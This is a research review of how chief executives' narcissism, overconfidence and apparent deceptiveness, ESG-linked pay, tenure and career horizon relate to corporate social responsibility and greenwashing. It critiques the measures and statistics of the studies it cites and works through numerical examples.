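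Buyl, Lokshin and Boone (2025), in *How institutional context affects narcissistic CEOs' CSR activities*, measured narcissism using the chief executive's photograph, the size of their signature and the number of people who signed the letter to shareholders, with fewer signatures counting as more narcissistic. They left out pronouns because recent research suggests that narcissists say "we" at least as often as other people, and pay because many companies outside the United States do not publish it in enough detail. The two signature items were closely related to the factor shared by all three items (loadings of 0.77 and 0.78), but the photograph was not (0.23). The index had a correlation of only 0.05 with narcissistic language in the same letters. However, Buyl and colleagues cite Junge and colleagues (2025), who found strong correlations among several indexes of this type.

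Petrenko, Aime and colleagues (2016), in *Corporate Social Responsibility or CEO Narcissism?*, measured narcissism more directly by having other people rate chief executives from video recordings, using established psychological scales. The ratings agreed well with Chatterjee and Hambrick's index. But raters see a public performance, which a media trainer may have coached. The method also excludes chief executives who avoid cameras, who may be the least narcissistic. Buyl and colleagues looked for recordings of 100 chief executives from companies outside the United States and Britain and found nothing suitable for 43 of them.

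### Signs of overconfidence

The standard measure of overconfidence, developed by the economists Malmendier and Tate, is based on how long chief executives keep their stock options. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose a chief executive has options to buy 100,000 shares at $30 each when they trade at $60. She could buy the shares, sell them and make $3 million. If she waits and the share price falls back to $30, she gets nothing. Her salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious person would cash in at least some of the options. One version of the measure counts a chief executive as overconfident if she repeatedly keeps options with five years left to run when the share price is at least 67 percent above the fixed price. Another counts her as overconfident if she keeps profitable options until their final year.

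A chief executive who delays exercising her stock options may have reasons other than overconfidence, such as tax, a taste for risk, or a board that expects her to hold on. She may also know good news that investors don't, although Malmendier and Tate found that holding options longer did not generally pay off. This measure of overconfidence partly reflects past success, because a chief executive can only count as overconfident if her company's shares have risen a lot.

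Malmendier and Tate also proposed a measure based on press coverage, which Tang and colleagues adapted. They searched newspapers and magazines for words such as "confident" and "optimistic" within ten words of a chief executive's name, and for words such as "cautious" and "frugal". The score is

hubris = (confident words − cautious words) / (confident words + cautious words)

A chief executive whom journalists describe with 12 confident words and 4 cautious ones scores (12 − 4)/16, or 0.5. A chief executive described with one confident word and no cautious ones gets the maximum score of 1, on almost no evidence. Journalists may also call chief executives confident because their companies are doing well, in which case the confidence may be justified.

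Other researchers measure overconfidence by the amount of optimistic language in a company's annual report. This is a poor choice for studying greenwashing because the same employees may write the annual report and the sustainability report. If they like optimistic language, the company will appear to have both an overconfident chief executive and exaggerated environmental claims.

### Opposite effects on social responsibility

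Petrenko and colleagues found that Fortune 500 companies with more narcissistic chief executives engaged in more CSR. They also found that narcissism weakened the effect of CSR on company performance, as one would expect if these chief executives chose projects to attract attention.

Tang and colleagues tested both traits using 769 yearly observations of American companies from 2003 to 2010. Their CSR measure came from the KLD database and combined seven areas, including the environment, employee relations and corporate governance. In each area they subtracted the number of concerns from the number of strengths. Each additional unit of narcissism was associated with a CSR score 0.119 higher the following year, and each additional unit of hubris with a score 0.200 lower. The narcissism result was only just significant, and fell slightly short of significance when the regression included both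 traits.

The study's method suggests that this may not be an effect of personality. The regression compares each company with itself over time, so it can detect an effect of narcissism only if the chief executive's narcissism score changes. But the sample contains 266 chief executives at 235 companies, so only about 31 companies could have changed their chief executive. Most changes in the score must therefore come from the same person having a larger photograph, more press releases or higher relative pay than before. Personality is unlikely to change that fast, but a company raising its public profile might make all of these changes and also expand its CSR programme.

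Tang and colleagues also examined how chief executives responded to companies that shared a director with their own. A narcissist should lose interest in CSR if these companies already do more of it, because she will no longer stand out. As predicted, each additional linked company with a better CSR record reduced the effect of narcissism by 0.032, so about four more would cancel it. Hubristic chief executives did even less CSR when more of the linked companies had worse records, but did not respond to those with better records. Tang and colleagues conclude that hubristic chief executives notice only information that confirms their existing beliefs.

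To check that narcissists respond to publicity, the researchers divided the seven areas of CSR into five with steady or growing press coverage and two with declining coverage. The effect of linked companies with better records was significant for the five (−0.152) but not for the two (−0.050). However, the first figure is the effect on the sum of five scores and the second is the effect on the sum of two. The average effects per area are −0.030 and −0.025, so narcissists responded about equally in both groups, and the test provides no real evidence that press coverage makes a difference.

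These two figures also make the size of the main effects uncertain. Their sum should be roughly the −0.032 for all seven areas, but it is about six times as large. This suggests that the main CSR measure was an average of the seven scores, although the paper describes it as a sum. If the seven areas are unrelated, a one-unit increase in narcissism raises CSR by 0.31 standard deviations if the measure is an average and by 0.045 if it is a sum.

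In *Strategic Leaders and Corporate Social Responsibility*, Wang, Devine and colleagues (2024) combined earlier research on how chief executives and directors affect CSR. The analysis covered 318 samples, according to a summary by UNLV, one of the researchers' universities. They found a positive link between narcissism and CSR, which Buyl and colleagues describe as relatively small.

The evidence on overconfidence is less consistent. *Managerial overconfidence, corporate social responsibility activities, and financial constraints*, which measured optimism in American annual reports from 1994 to 2016, found less CSR at companies with more overconfident chief executives. *Overconfident bosses don't just look bad, they're worse for society*, a 2016 World Economic Forum article by researchers, reported the same and added that women chief executives were less overconfident than men and invested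 more in CSR. But research described on an LSE blog links hubris to more environmental innovation, which would make sense if confident chief executives were more willing to bet on unproven clean technology. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Social Responsibility*, a review of 62 studies, found positive, negative and curved relationships, and attributes the disagreement to differences in measures and circumstances.

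### What narcissists choose to do

If narcissistic chief executives want admiration, they should prefer CSR that outsiders can see. Al-Shammari, Rasheed and Al-Shammari (2019), in *CEO narcissism and corporate social responsibility*, tested this with 134 Fortune 500 chief executives between 2008 and 2013. Narcissism was associated with more CSR aimed at people outside the company, such as local communities, but had no significant link with CSR aimed at employees. Buyl and colleagues also cite Chen, Zhang and Jia (2021), who found that narcissists paid more attention to CSR unrelated to the company's main business (for an oil company, this could mean sponsoring a museum) and less to CSR within it (such as repairing leaking pipes).

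Narcissists also seem to prefer CSR that distinguishes them from their competitors. *Sameness and/or otherness* used 509 yearly observations from 2006 to 2013, and found that companies with narcissistic chief executives conformed less to the usual range of CSR activities and differed more in what they emphasised. But Al-Shammari and Rasheed (2022) found that CSR at Fortune 500 companies rose with chief executives' narcissism only up to a point, and then fell. They argue that extreme narcissists find other actions that attract more attention. If so, whether a study finds a positive or negative relationship could depend on how many extreme narcissists it includes.

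Countries may also differ in what attracts admiration. Buyl and colleagues studied 493 chief executives of 148 large companies in 18 countries from 2002 to 2023. They distinguished economies that rely mainly on competitive markets, such as the United States, from those where companies coordinate more with trade unions and banks, such as Austria. They expected audiences in market-based economies to admire charitable giving, and those in coordinated economies to prefer "strategic CSR", such as reducing emissions and improving working conditions. The table shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more narcissism.

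| Type of economy | Charitable giving relative to sales | Strategic CSR |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +14.8% (not significant) | −3.4% |
| Average market-based economy | +13.4% (not significant) | −3.2% |
| Average coordinated economy | −20.4% | +0.4% (not significant) |
| Austria | −31.8% | +1.6% |

The American results resemble greenwashing, since narcissistic chief executives there gave more to charity and did less of the costly work. But this pattern partly disappeared when the researchers analysed the two types of economy separately. Narcissism was associated with more giving in both types, but had no link with strategic CSR in market-based economies. The measure of giving is also ambiguous, because nearly half of the observations contained no reported donations and the researchers counted these as zero. A narcissist who publicised donations that another chief executive would have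 kept private would therefore appear more generous. The researchers found a similar pattern among companies that reported donations, so publicity probably does not explain all of it.

Media praise may affect narcissistic male and female leaders differently. Gloor, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing – Or Escaping – The Limelight of Sustainability Media Attention?*, combined data on S&P 1500 companies with an experiment on senior managers. After positive coverage of their companies' sustainability, more narcissistic men tended to improve environmental performance, while more narcissistic women tended to move away from further environmental efforts. The University of St.Gallen (2026), where two of the researchers work, links this difference to society's expectations of leaders and reactions to them, and recommends that companies recognise men's and women's environmental commitment equally.

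Women run only a small minority of S&P 1500 companies, so the estimate for them is based on few people, though the experiment makes a chance result less likely. The finding for men also suggests that praise can encourage action as well as talk. If a man responds to flattering coverage by cutting pollution, any gap between his company's reputation and its conduct should narrow. The gap could widen if a woman reduces her efforts after such coverage, even if her company makes no new claims.

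### Tests of greenwashing itself

Very few studies compare a chief executive's personality with both what the company says and what it does. In the closest peer-reviewed test, *CEO overconfidence and CSR decoupling*, Su and Sauerwald (2019) studied S&P 500 companies from 2006 to 2014. They measured how far the optimistic tone of a company's CSR report exceeded its social performance, and found a larger gap at companies with overconfident chief executives.

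They attribute the gap to a bias in the chief executive's thinking rather than to opportunism. An optimist may write glowingly about everything, including the environment, and believe it. This still counts as greenwashing under the wider definition, which does not require intent. However, the threat of a fine may not deter someone who thinks she is telling the truth, whereas a well-informed colleague might correct her. Su and Sauerwald found that overconfidence had a weaker effect where outside directors had expertise in CSR and owned shares in the company, which supports the argument that directors need expertise to challenge claims.

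Two master's theses provide minor evidence, mostly of no effect. *To what extent does the personality trait of CEOs influence greenwashing behaviours* (2026) examined listed American companies from 2007 to 2022. Narcissism and most other traits had no significant link with greenwashing. Overconfident chief executives greenwashed less, contrary to the thesis's prediction and to Su and Sauerwald's result. The two results on overconfidence could both be correct if the studies measured greenwashing differently. An overconfident chief executive who sees no need to please outsiders might publish a short report in glowing language, which would score high for optimistic tone but low for the amount disclosed.

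The other thesis, *CEO narcissism and CSR decoupling* (2023), measured the narcissism of European chief executives by how they spoke in interviews, and decoupling by the mismatch between a company's external and internal CSR actions. It found no link between narcissism and decoupling or greenwashing. Companies with narcissistic chief executives did take fewer internal actions, which resembles Al-Shammari and colleagues' finding that narcissists favour visible CSR. With external actions unchanged, fewer internal ones should have produced a larger mismatch. The small sample, a limitation noted in the thesis, may explain why it did not find one.

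Narcissists do not necessarily publish more environmental information either. In *The impact of chief executive officer narcissism on environmental, social, and governance reporting*, Kind, Zeppenfeld and Lueg studied 57 large and medium-sized German companies from 2016 to 2020. Companies with more narcissistic chief executives reported less about the environment and about governance. The data came from Bloomberg, which counts figures on matters such as water use and waste, and few people win admiration by reporting these. A narcissist could neglect such figures while giving speeches about the environment, and the neglect would lower her company's Yu score.

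### Deceptive language in shareholder letters

Hofmann and Zacherl, in *Greenwashing and CEO integrity*, tried to identify dishonest chief executives directly. They relied on Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), who found that deceptive American executives used extremely positive words more often and made more appeals to general knowledge, such as "as everyone knows". These executives also used fewer words about shareholder value and fewer that express anxiety.

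Hofmann and Zacherl counted these four kinds of words in letters to shareholders from large and medium-sized listed German companies. For each kind, a letter got 2 points if it was in the more deceptive half of the sample and 1 point otherwise. A letter with many extremely positive words, many appeals to general knowledge, few words about shareholder value and many anxious words would score 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 out of 8. The researchers labelled the third of chief executives with the highest scores "deceptive" and the third with the lowest "truthful", and left out the middle third.

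They then counted each company's "green tweets", Twitter posts containing at least one environmental word, from 2015 to 2020. They compared these counts with the yearly change in the company's carbon emissions, using 1,120 monthly observations. When emissions growth was one standard deviation higher, companies with deceptive chief executives posted almost one more green tweet a month, while those with truthful chief executives posted roughly two fewer.

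This result is weaker when the researchers compare each company with itself over time. When emissions rise, the increase in green tweets under deceptive chief executives is no longer significant. There is still evidence that companies with truthful chief executives post fewer green tweets relative to those with deceptive ones.

The emissions data are also skewed. The average yearly change was a rise of 27 percent but the median was a fall of 2 percent, so a few companies must have reported very large increases. Some may have bought other companies or begun to count their suppliers' emissions. The researchers found similar results when they excluded suppliers' emissions, but an acquisition would still raise a company's total. A company that tweets about the environment after such a change is not necessarily hiding anything.

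The deception score does not clearly measure dishonesty either. An overconfident chief executive would also use many extremely positive words and few anxious ones, so the score may partly measure overconfidence. Speechwriters, rather than the chief executives, may also have written the letters. As a check, Hofmann and Zacherl used another set of word counts, which rates people as more deceptive when they refer to themselves less, and found broadly similar results. Writing "I" often makes a chief executive look more truthful on that test but more narcissistic on Chatterjee and Hambrick's index.

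Hofmann and Zacherl also argue that investors see through deceptive chief executives. At companies with deceptive chief executives, an increase of one standard deviation in green tweets was associated with a share return 0.2 percentage points lower over three days, compared with 0.006 points higher at companies with truthful ones. The link was no longer significant over 30 days, though share prices vary so much in a month that a lasting effect of 0.2 points would be hard to detect. Companies with deceptive chief executives also had slightly worse environmental ratings from Refinitiv when they posted more green tweets. If raters discount such claims, greenwashing may benefit these companies less than they expect.

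### Whether more CSR means more greenwashing

Narcissistic chief executives' greater CSR activity does not show that they greenwash more. Most studies estimate something closer to the effect of narcissism on a company's performance than on its claims, and better performance means less greenwashing unless claims rise even more. A chief executive who buys solar panels to win praise still reduces her company's emissions. *CEO narcissism and CSR*, a study of an emerging market, found that narcissistic chief executives led their companies to signal virtue and that CSR spending then increased, so some action followed the signalling.

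The argument that narcissistic chief executives greenwash more depends partly on what CSR ratings measure. Some of the extra CSR may consist of announcements, because companies also earn rating points for published policies. Narcissists prefer visible projects, so they may also neglect less visible ones, such as maintaining pollution controls. A company can raise its CSR score by sponsoring a park while polluting as much as before. *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, 2026) combined 420 studies and found that chief executives' characteristics were linked less consistently to irresponsible conduct than to CSR, so a trait that increases CSR does not necessarily reduce harm.

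Sponsoring a park is greenwashing only if it makes a company's environmental record look better than it is. Research on narcissism and CSR suggests that narcissistic chief executives have a plausible motive to greenwash, but the few direct tests have not found that they do. The evidence for overconfidence as a predictor is somewhat stronger because Su and Sauerwald compared claims with conduct, but theirs is a single study, and one of the theses found the opposite.

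## Executive pay, tenure and career horizon

Many boards now link part of executives' pay to ESG results. In *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023) give the example of Heidelberg Materials, a cement maker that pledged to reach net-zero emissions and then announced in 2021 that its top executives' bonuses would depend on its emission goals. They suggest that companies may do this partly to make such pledges more credible.

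ESG-linked pay has spread quickly among large American companies. In *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria*, Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that 12 percent of S&P 500 companies used it in 2004 and 37 percent in 2013. By 2024 about three-quarters did, according to Tonello.

### How a bonus plan works

Chief executives of large American companies usually receive a salary, an annual bonus, and shares or options that reward them over several years. In 2020, bonuses made up 21.5 percent of chief executives' pay at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad share index, according to *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2023).

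A bonus plan lists several metrics, such as profit or carbon emissions, and gives each one a weight and a target. At the end of the year, a committee of directors compares the results with the targets and works out the payment. Many plans also let the committee adjust the total or judge a loosely defined goal such as "leadership". In 2013 the American utility Xcel Energy based 20 percent of its executives' annual bonus on environmental goals, 15 percent on safety and 5 percent on employee satisfaction.

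The share of an executive's pay that depends on a metric is the bonus's share of her pay multiplied by the metric's weight in the bonus. If a chief executive earns $10 million a year, 20 percent of it as a bonus, and emissions determine 10 percent of the bonus, then 2 percent of her pay, or $200,000, depends on emissions. If the pay committee can also raise or lower the whole $2 million bonus by 10 percent, it can give back everything she lost by missing the emissions target.

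Even a $200,000 emissions bonus can be a strong incentive if the executive bears little of the cost of a clean-up. Suppose she owns $50 million of shares in a company worth $20 billion, or 0.25 percent of it. Pollution equipment that costs $40 million and earns nothing lowers the value of her shares by $100,000, so the emissions bonus more than compensates her. But if buying the equipment would also make her miss the profit targets that decide the other $1.8 million of her bonus, she will probably not buy it. A small weight on emissions may therefore have a large effect or none, depending on the rest of the plan.

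A bonus plan pays executives for the results the pay committee measures, even if those results are false. If Volkswagen had linked bonuses to its cars' results in the official emissions test, it would have paid its executives for low readings produced by software that cheated the test.

### Evidence that conduct improves

Flammer and her co-authors read the pay disclosures of S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2013, which gave them 4,533 yearly observations. They compared each company with itself before and after it linked executives' pay to CSR, and controlled for size, profitability, debt, cash and the rest of the pay plan.

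| Outcome | Average | Change after linking pay to CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions (logarithmic scale) | 0.27 | −0.087 |
| Number of strengths in KLD's CSR ratings | 3.84 | +0.21 (just short of significance) |
| Green patents as a share of the company's patents | 23% | +2.8 points |
| Market value of assets relative to book value | 1.98 | +0.06 |

The details fit the idea that executives respond to what they are paid for. On the same scale, toxic emissions fell by 0.129 when the pay plan mentioned the environment or local communities, but did not change significantly when it mentioned only employees and customers. Effects were also larger when CSR accounted for more of executives' pay. Among companies that disclosed the amount, CSR accounted for an average of 4.2 percent of pay, or about $220,000 for an executive on the sample's average pay of $5.3 million.

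Flammer and colleagues report that toxic emissions fell by 8.7 percent, but the true percentage is uncertain. Many companies release no toxic chemicals, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added 1 to every company's emissions before taking logarithms. A change of −0.087 in this measure means a fall of 8.4 percent for a company with 100 units of emissions, but 36 percent for a company with 0.30 units, which is equivalent to the sample average of the logarithmic measure. The percentage would also have been different if the researchers had measured emissions in other units.

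It is also unclear whether the pay plans caused the changes. A board may add an emissions target when it already plans to close a dirty factory, because executives like targets they expect to meet. To separate the effect of pay from such plans, Flammer and colleagues used state laws that explicitly allow directors to consider the interests of employees, communities and the environment. Companies incorporated in states that passed such a law became 14.4 percentage points more likely to link pay to CSR, presumably for reasons unrelated to their own plans.

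But only Texas and Nebraska passed one of these laws during the period, so the test depends on few companies. Its estimates should be much less precise than the original ones and differ from them by chance. Yet the two sets of estimates are identical to three decimal places for toxic emissions, green patents and market value, and the new estimate for market value is almost as precise as the original. This is hard to explain, so the test adds little to the case that pay plans cause the improvement.

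Cohen and her co-authors studied a larger and more recent sample of 4,395 listed companies in 21 countries from 2011 to 2020. ESG-linked pay in general had no significant association with changes in carbon emissions, but emissions fell at companies whose pay plans included a metric specifically for carbon.

Planned closures are a problem for that result too. The researchers also measured only emissions from a company's own operations, which it can reduce by selling a power station that then pollutes just as much under its new owner. And their emissions data came from Trucost, which estimates a company's emissions when the company doesn't publish them. If a company starts publishing its emissions because executives' pay now depends on them, and its figure is lower than Trucost's earlier estimate, the data will show a cut even if emissions didn't fall.

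Executives' pay varied only slightly with emissions. At companies with ESG-linked pay, a 1 percent cut in emissions was associated with about 0.05 percent more salary and bonus. If the relationship holds for larger cuts, an executive who reduced emissions by a fifth would earn about 1 percent more. Cohen and colleagues say their results on outcomes are not statistically strong.

### Vague goals and small weights

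Bebchuk and Tallarita are much more sceptical. They examined how 97 of the largest American companies paid their chief executives in 2020. Slightly more than half used some ESG metric. Most of these metrics concerned employees, and only 39 percent of the companies using ESG metrics had an environmental one.

They asked whether an outsider could tell if the executive had earned the money. To judge this, an outsider needs a clear goal, a published result and enough context to know whether the goal was difficult. For example, a company that announces it has met its renewable energy target may have already met it when it set the target.

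Eighteen companies had a clear goal for at least one metric, and nine published a result. Only the electricity company Exelon met all three requirements, and its metrics were how often customers lost power and for how long. These are ordinary measures of service, so none of the companies had an environmental target that outsiders could properly check.

Only 27 percent of the companies with ESG metrics disclosed how much weight the metrics carried in executive pay, and most of those tied between 1.5 and 3 percent of total pay to ESG. The highest weight was 12.5 percent, at the electricity company Southern.

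Cohen and colleagues report that ESG metrics determine an average of 13 percent of short-term incentive pay and 16 percent of long-term incentive pay. For a bonus that makes up 21.5 percent of pay, 13 percent is only 2.8 percent of the total, which is within Bebchuk and Tallarita's usual range. Sixteen percent of long-term pay would be a much stronger incentive, because shares and options make up most of what a large company's chief executive earns. However, most ESG metrics are in the annual bonus. Bebchuk and Tallarita say this may be because long-term plans get favourable accounting treatment only if their targets are objective.

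*All Hat and No Cattle*, by Efing, Ehmann and colleagues, examines the pay of European executives from 2013 to 2020. By the end of that period, about 60 percent of them had ESG criteria in their pay, but binding targets accounted for only 2 to 5 percent of incentive pay, according to HEC Paris, the business school where one of the researchers works. The paper found that most of the metrics gave the pay committee a lot of discretion. Weak metrics were common at banks and other financial firms, at large companies, and among the most publicly visible executives. The researchers consider this pattern consistent with greenwashing.

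That interpretation is plausible, because a company that wanted only to impress the public would start with its best-known executives. But a sincere board might also start with them, because they have the most power over the company's conduct. The small weights and the committee's discretion are better evidence that the metrics are symbolic, because they weaken the incentive for any executive who receives it.

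Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that larger weights would not help, because ESG covers too many things to measure. An executive with a bonus for cutting carbon emissions has a reason to neglect wastewater, because her bonus does not depend on it. Bebchuk and Tallarita also suspect that executives favour vague metrics because these provide extra pay that does not depend on results.

Evidence on this suspicion conflicts. Cohen and colleagues found that companies with ESG-linked pay did not pay their chief executives unusually well. These companies also had more independent directors, who should resist overpaying. But the study compared each chief executive's pay with the median for companies of similar size in the same industry. It also found that companies were more likely to adopt ESG-linked pay when others in their industry had it. If a whole industry adopted it and all its chief executives'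 pay rose, this comparison would not show the increase.

In a doctoral thesis, Wang (2025) found that adding ESG criteria increased chief executives' pay, especially the part paid in shares. Companies were 2.7 percent more likely to adopt ESG-linked pay if companies that shared a director with them had done so, and their ESG performance did not significantly improve afterwards. They seem to have been copying other companies more than trying to solve a problem.

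Some companies, however, also change the rest of the pay plan, which they would have little reason to do if the ESG metric were only for show. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, describes a study of more than 22,000 observations of pay metrics at 735 American companies. When companies added an ESG metric, they made pay about a fifth less sensitive to financial results, on average. The researchers explain this with a theory by the economists Holmström and Milgrom. An executive with a large reward for profit and a small one for the environment will ignore the environment, so the company has to weaken the reward for profit. In the earlier example, reducing the $1.8 million that depended on profit would make the pollution equipment more attractive. But the same change would also suit an executive who wanted her pay to depend less on results.

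### Paying for a better rating

Most of this research measures emissions or CSR performance, not greenwashing. The most direct test is a 2025 study by Eliwa, Saleh and Ahmed, summarised in Mirova's *Aligning Pay With Purpose*. Using 36,055 yearly observations from 40 countries between 2005 and 2023, they found that the gap between companies' ESG commitments and their actions was significantly smaller at companies that linked executives' pay to ESG targets.

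They also distinguished companies that overstate their ESG record from those that understate it. ESG-linked pay reduced overstatement but seemed to encourage understatement, which researchers sometimes call brownwashing. One explanation is that executives who are paid for ESG results concentrate on improving them and lose interest in publicity.

Most gap scores use an ESG rating to measure action. With these scores, the same two results could appear without any change in what companies say. Suppose two companies with gap scores of 0.5 and −0.5 both link pay to ESG, and their performance ratings each rise by 0.3 standard deviations while their reports stay the same. Their gap scores fall to 0.2 and −0.8, so the first company now seems to exaggerate less and the second to understate more.

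Cohen and colleagues found that two of three major ESG ratings improved after companies adopted ESG-linked pay. Some of the improvement could be automatic, because a rating can count pay policy as part of governance.

The problem is more serious when the bonus depends on a rating, as it does at some companies. Suppose an executive will receive $200,000 if her company's environmental rating rises by 5 points out of 100. If the rating consists of 70 equally weighted items, the company must satisfy four more. It could do so with $10 million of pollution-control equipment, or with four written policies that cost $100,000 to prepare. Her bonus is the same either way, but the policies reduce profit less, which makes her profit targets easier to meet.

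As with independent directors, the Yu score could then fall while Ghitti and colleagues' main measure rose, although the company's pollution had not changed.

A pay target based on tons of a pollutant emitted is harder to meet through paperwork alone, especially if an independent party measures the emissions. Executives could still meet it by selling a factory or choosing a convenient base year. A pay committee could reduce this risk by not counting reductions from factory sales and by publishing the figures for earlier years.

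Share ownership can also reward executives for appearances. Mirova's *Executive Compensation, Sustainable Compensation Policy, Carbon Performance and Market Value* summarises a study by Haque and Ntim of 4,379 yearly observations from 13 European countries between 2002 and 2016. Companies had higher market values when they had better carbon processes, such as policies and initiatives for reducing emissions, but not when they actually cut emissions. If investors respond this way, an executive who owns a lot of shares gains more from announcing a carbon policy than from carrying it out.

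### New and long-serving chief executives

What an executive will do to earn a bonus also depends on her tenure (the number of years she has been in the job) and her career horizon (the number of years she expects to stay before she retires or moves on).

A new chief executive has to convince directors and investors that they chose the right person. Equipment that cuts pollution may take years to show results, but she can announce a sustainability strategy in her first month. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2019), in *CEO Tenure and Corporate Social Responsibility Performance*, found that companies' CSR performance was higher in a chief executive's early years than later, which fits the idea that new chief executives use CSR to win approval.

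A high CSR score early in an executive's tenure could reflect real improvement or a burst of announcements, so it doesn't establish that new executives greenwash more. If it mostly reflects announcements, greenwashing may appear only later, when the announced plans go unfunded.

A new executive also has a reason to be candid. If she discovers in her first year that the company has been leaving a pollutant out of its reports, she can publish the figure, blame her predecessor and take credit for any later reduction. After ten years in office, she can't disclose the omission without admitting that she allowed it.

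Long-serving chief executives are also harder to remove, partly because they have helped choose more of the directors. This gives them more freedom to greenwash but may also give them less reason to, since they no longer need to win anyone over.

Dismissals for greenwashing make the effect of tenure harder to measure. In a hypothetical group of 100 new chief executives, 30 greenwash. Each year, one in ten of the remaining greenwashers is exposed and dismissed, and nobody else leaves. After ten years, about 10 of the 30 greenwashers are still in office, along with all 70 of the others. The proportion who greenwash has fallen from 30 to 13 percent, although no individual has changed. A researcher who compared long-serving chief executives with new ones would wrongly conclude that experience makes them less likely to greenwash.

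Dismissals can also mislead researchers who use incidents to identify greenwashing. A scandal that leads to a chief executive's dismissal shortens her tenure, so scandals will be concentrated among executives with short tenures. Researchers can partly avoid this by recording tenure when the misleading claim was made instead of when it became public.

### The last years before retirement

An executive who is about to retire may never benefit from a slow investment. Suppose a cleaner production process would cost her $150,000 in lost bonus this year and then add $50,000 a year to her bonus from the third year on. If she stayed for ten years, she would collect the extra $50,000 eight times and come out $250,000 ahead, but if she left after four, she would collect it only twice and lose $50,000. She would break even in the fifth year.

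An executive who is about to leave is also less likely to be in office when a false claim comes to light. At Volkswagen, nine years passed between the start of work on the diesel engine and the formal accusation. Suppose a false claim would earn an executive $300,000 now, and exposure while she is in office would cost her $1 million. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent each year, she has a 19 percent chance of being caught over two years and a 65 percent chance over ten. The expected cost is $190,000 over two years and $650,000 over ten, so she profits from the claim only if she is leaving soon.

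Some executives near retirement will worry less about next quarter's profits because they no longer need another job, and they may want to be remembered for cleaning up the company. But wanting a good legacy can also encourage greenwashing if they care more about favorable press when they leave than about the company's emissions afterward.

Oh, Chang and Cheng (2016), in *When CEO Career Horizon Problems Matter for Corporate Social Responsibility*, link a shorter career horizon to less CSR. They also examine how this link depends on how much freedom an industry gives its managers and on whether the firm has large shareholders. Both factors are relevant to greenwashing because they affect whether a retiring executive can neglect long-term investments. But lower CSR means more greenwashing only if the company does not reduce its claims accordingly.

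Executives far from retirement can also focus on the short term. Flammer and colleagues cite a survey by Graham and colleagues (2005) in which 78 percent of executives said they would give up long-term value for the sake of short-term earnings figures. Researchers who assume that only older executives are short-sighted could therefore underestimate the problem among younger ones, who also have to worry about being fired.

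Flammer and colleagues argue that linking pay to CSR makes executives think further ahead. As evidence, they counted phrases such as "long term" and "short term" in companies' annual reports and calculated the share that referred to the long term. The share rose by 1.2 percentage points after a company linked pay to CSR, from an average of 75 percent, an increase of only 0.08 standard deviations. A simple count would also include accounting phrases such as "long-term debt", so a company that borrowed more could seem to be thinking further ahead.

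An annual bonus rewards one year's results, so it is poorly suited to lengthening an executive's horizon. An executive two years from retirement will gain little from an emissions target that the company can meet only in year five, however heavily her bonus weights it. Boards can address the problem more directly by requiring her to keep some of her shares for several years after she leaves, or by reserving the right to take back past bonuses if a claim turns out to be false. In the example of the false claim, the right to recover the $300,000 after she retires would remove much of the advantage of leaving early.

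### Separating tenure from age

Researchers often use age to estimate how long a chief executive has left in the job. But long-serving chief executives also tend to be older, so a study that includes only age or only tenure may mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

| | Age at appointment | Age now | Years in office | Years until retirement at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 45 | 60 | 15 | 5 |
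| Beth | 58 | 60 | 2 | 5 |
| Carol | 45 | 47 | 2 | 18 |

Anna and Beth have the same career horizon, so a difference in greenwashing between companies led by people like them could come from tenure. Beth and Carol have the same tenure, so a difference there could come from career horizon. Comparing Anna with Carol would mix the two effects.

Following the same chief executive over time can't separate the effects of age and tenure, because both increase by one each year. This limits the usefulness of fixed effects. Researchers have to compare different chief executives, and boards that appoint a 58-year-old may differ from boards that appoint a 45-year-old. For example, a troubled company may want an experienced person for a few years, and its troubles could affect both its spending on pollution control and its environmental claims.

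Age also reflects more than the time until retirement. People born in different decades may have different views about the environment, and a 60-year-old may have more savings and so less need for a bonus. Compulsory retirement could help isolate the effect of career horizon. If some companies require chief executives to leave at 65 and others do not, researchers could compare 62-year-olds with equal tenure at both kinds of company. Those who must leave have three years left, while the others may have ten. A wider gap between claims and emissions among those who must leave, but not among 50-year-olds at the same companies, would suggest that nearing retirement encourages greenwashing.

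## How well these characteristics predict greenwashing together

How well a company's size, ownership, board and chief executive together predict greenwashing depends on what "predict" means. Researchers usually mean that a characteristic is associated with greenwashing scores in data they already have. Even a close association can be of little use to an investor who wants to know which companies will greenwash next year, or to a regulator who wants to know whether requiring more independent directors would reduce greenwashing.

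### How much of the variation they explain

Yu and colleagues tested company characteristics, country factors and foreign listings separately and then together. They report adjusted R-squared, the share of the variation in greenwashing scores that a regression accounts for, with a small deduction for each extra predictor.

| Predictors in the regression | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Foreign listing only | 4.2% |
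| Country factors only (corruption, political rights and national income) | 5.6% |
| Company characteristics only | 17.5% |
| Company characteristics and country factors | 19.5% |
| All of them | 20.5% |

The full regression leaves almost 80 percent of the variation unexplained. Guessing the average score for every company gives a typical error of one standard deviation, or 0.79. The full regression reduces the typical error to 0.79 × √(1 − 0.205), or 0.70. If the scores follow a bell curve, it would rank two random companies correctly about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

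Some of the unexplained variation may be noise that no characteristic could predict. In the earlier example, random error in the two ratings made up nearly half the variance of the gap score. With that much error, the regression would account for about two-fifths of the variation that isn't random.

Most of the explained variation comes from the share of independent directors and institutional ownership, which have correlations of −0.38 and −0.31 with the greenwashing score. Given their correlation with each other (0.49), these two characteristics alone would explain about 16 percent of the variation. The other company characteristics, including size, profitability, debt and board size, therefore add very little. Independent directors can also lower the score automatically through the governance part of the performance rating, so some of the 16 percent may have nothing to do with greenwashing.

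The five versions of the full regression explain between 15.6 and 20.5 percent of the variation in greenwashing. The low figures come from versions that use the Human Development Index instead of national income, and they are below the 17.5 percent explained by company characteristics alone. Adding predictors should barely reduce the fit for the same companies, so the versions probably cover different companies. This means the explained share depends partly on which companies are in the sample.

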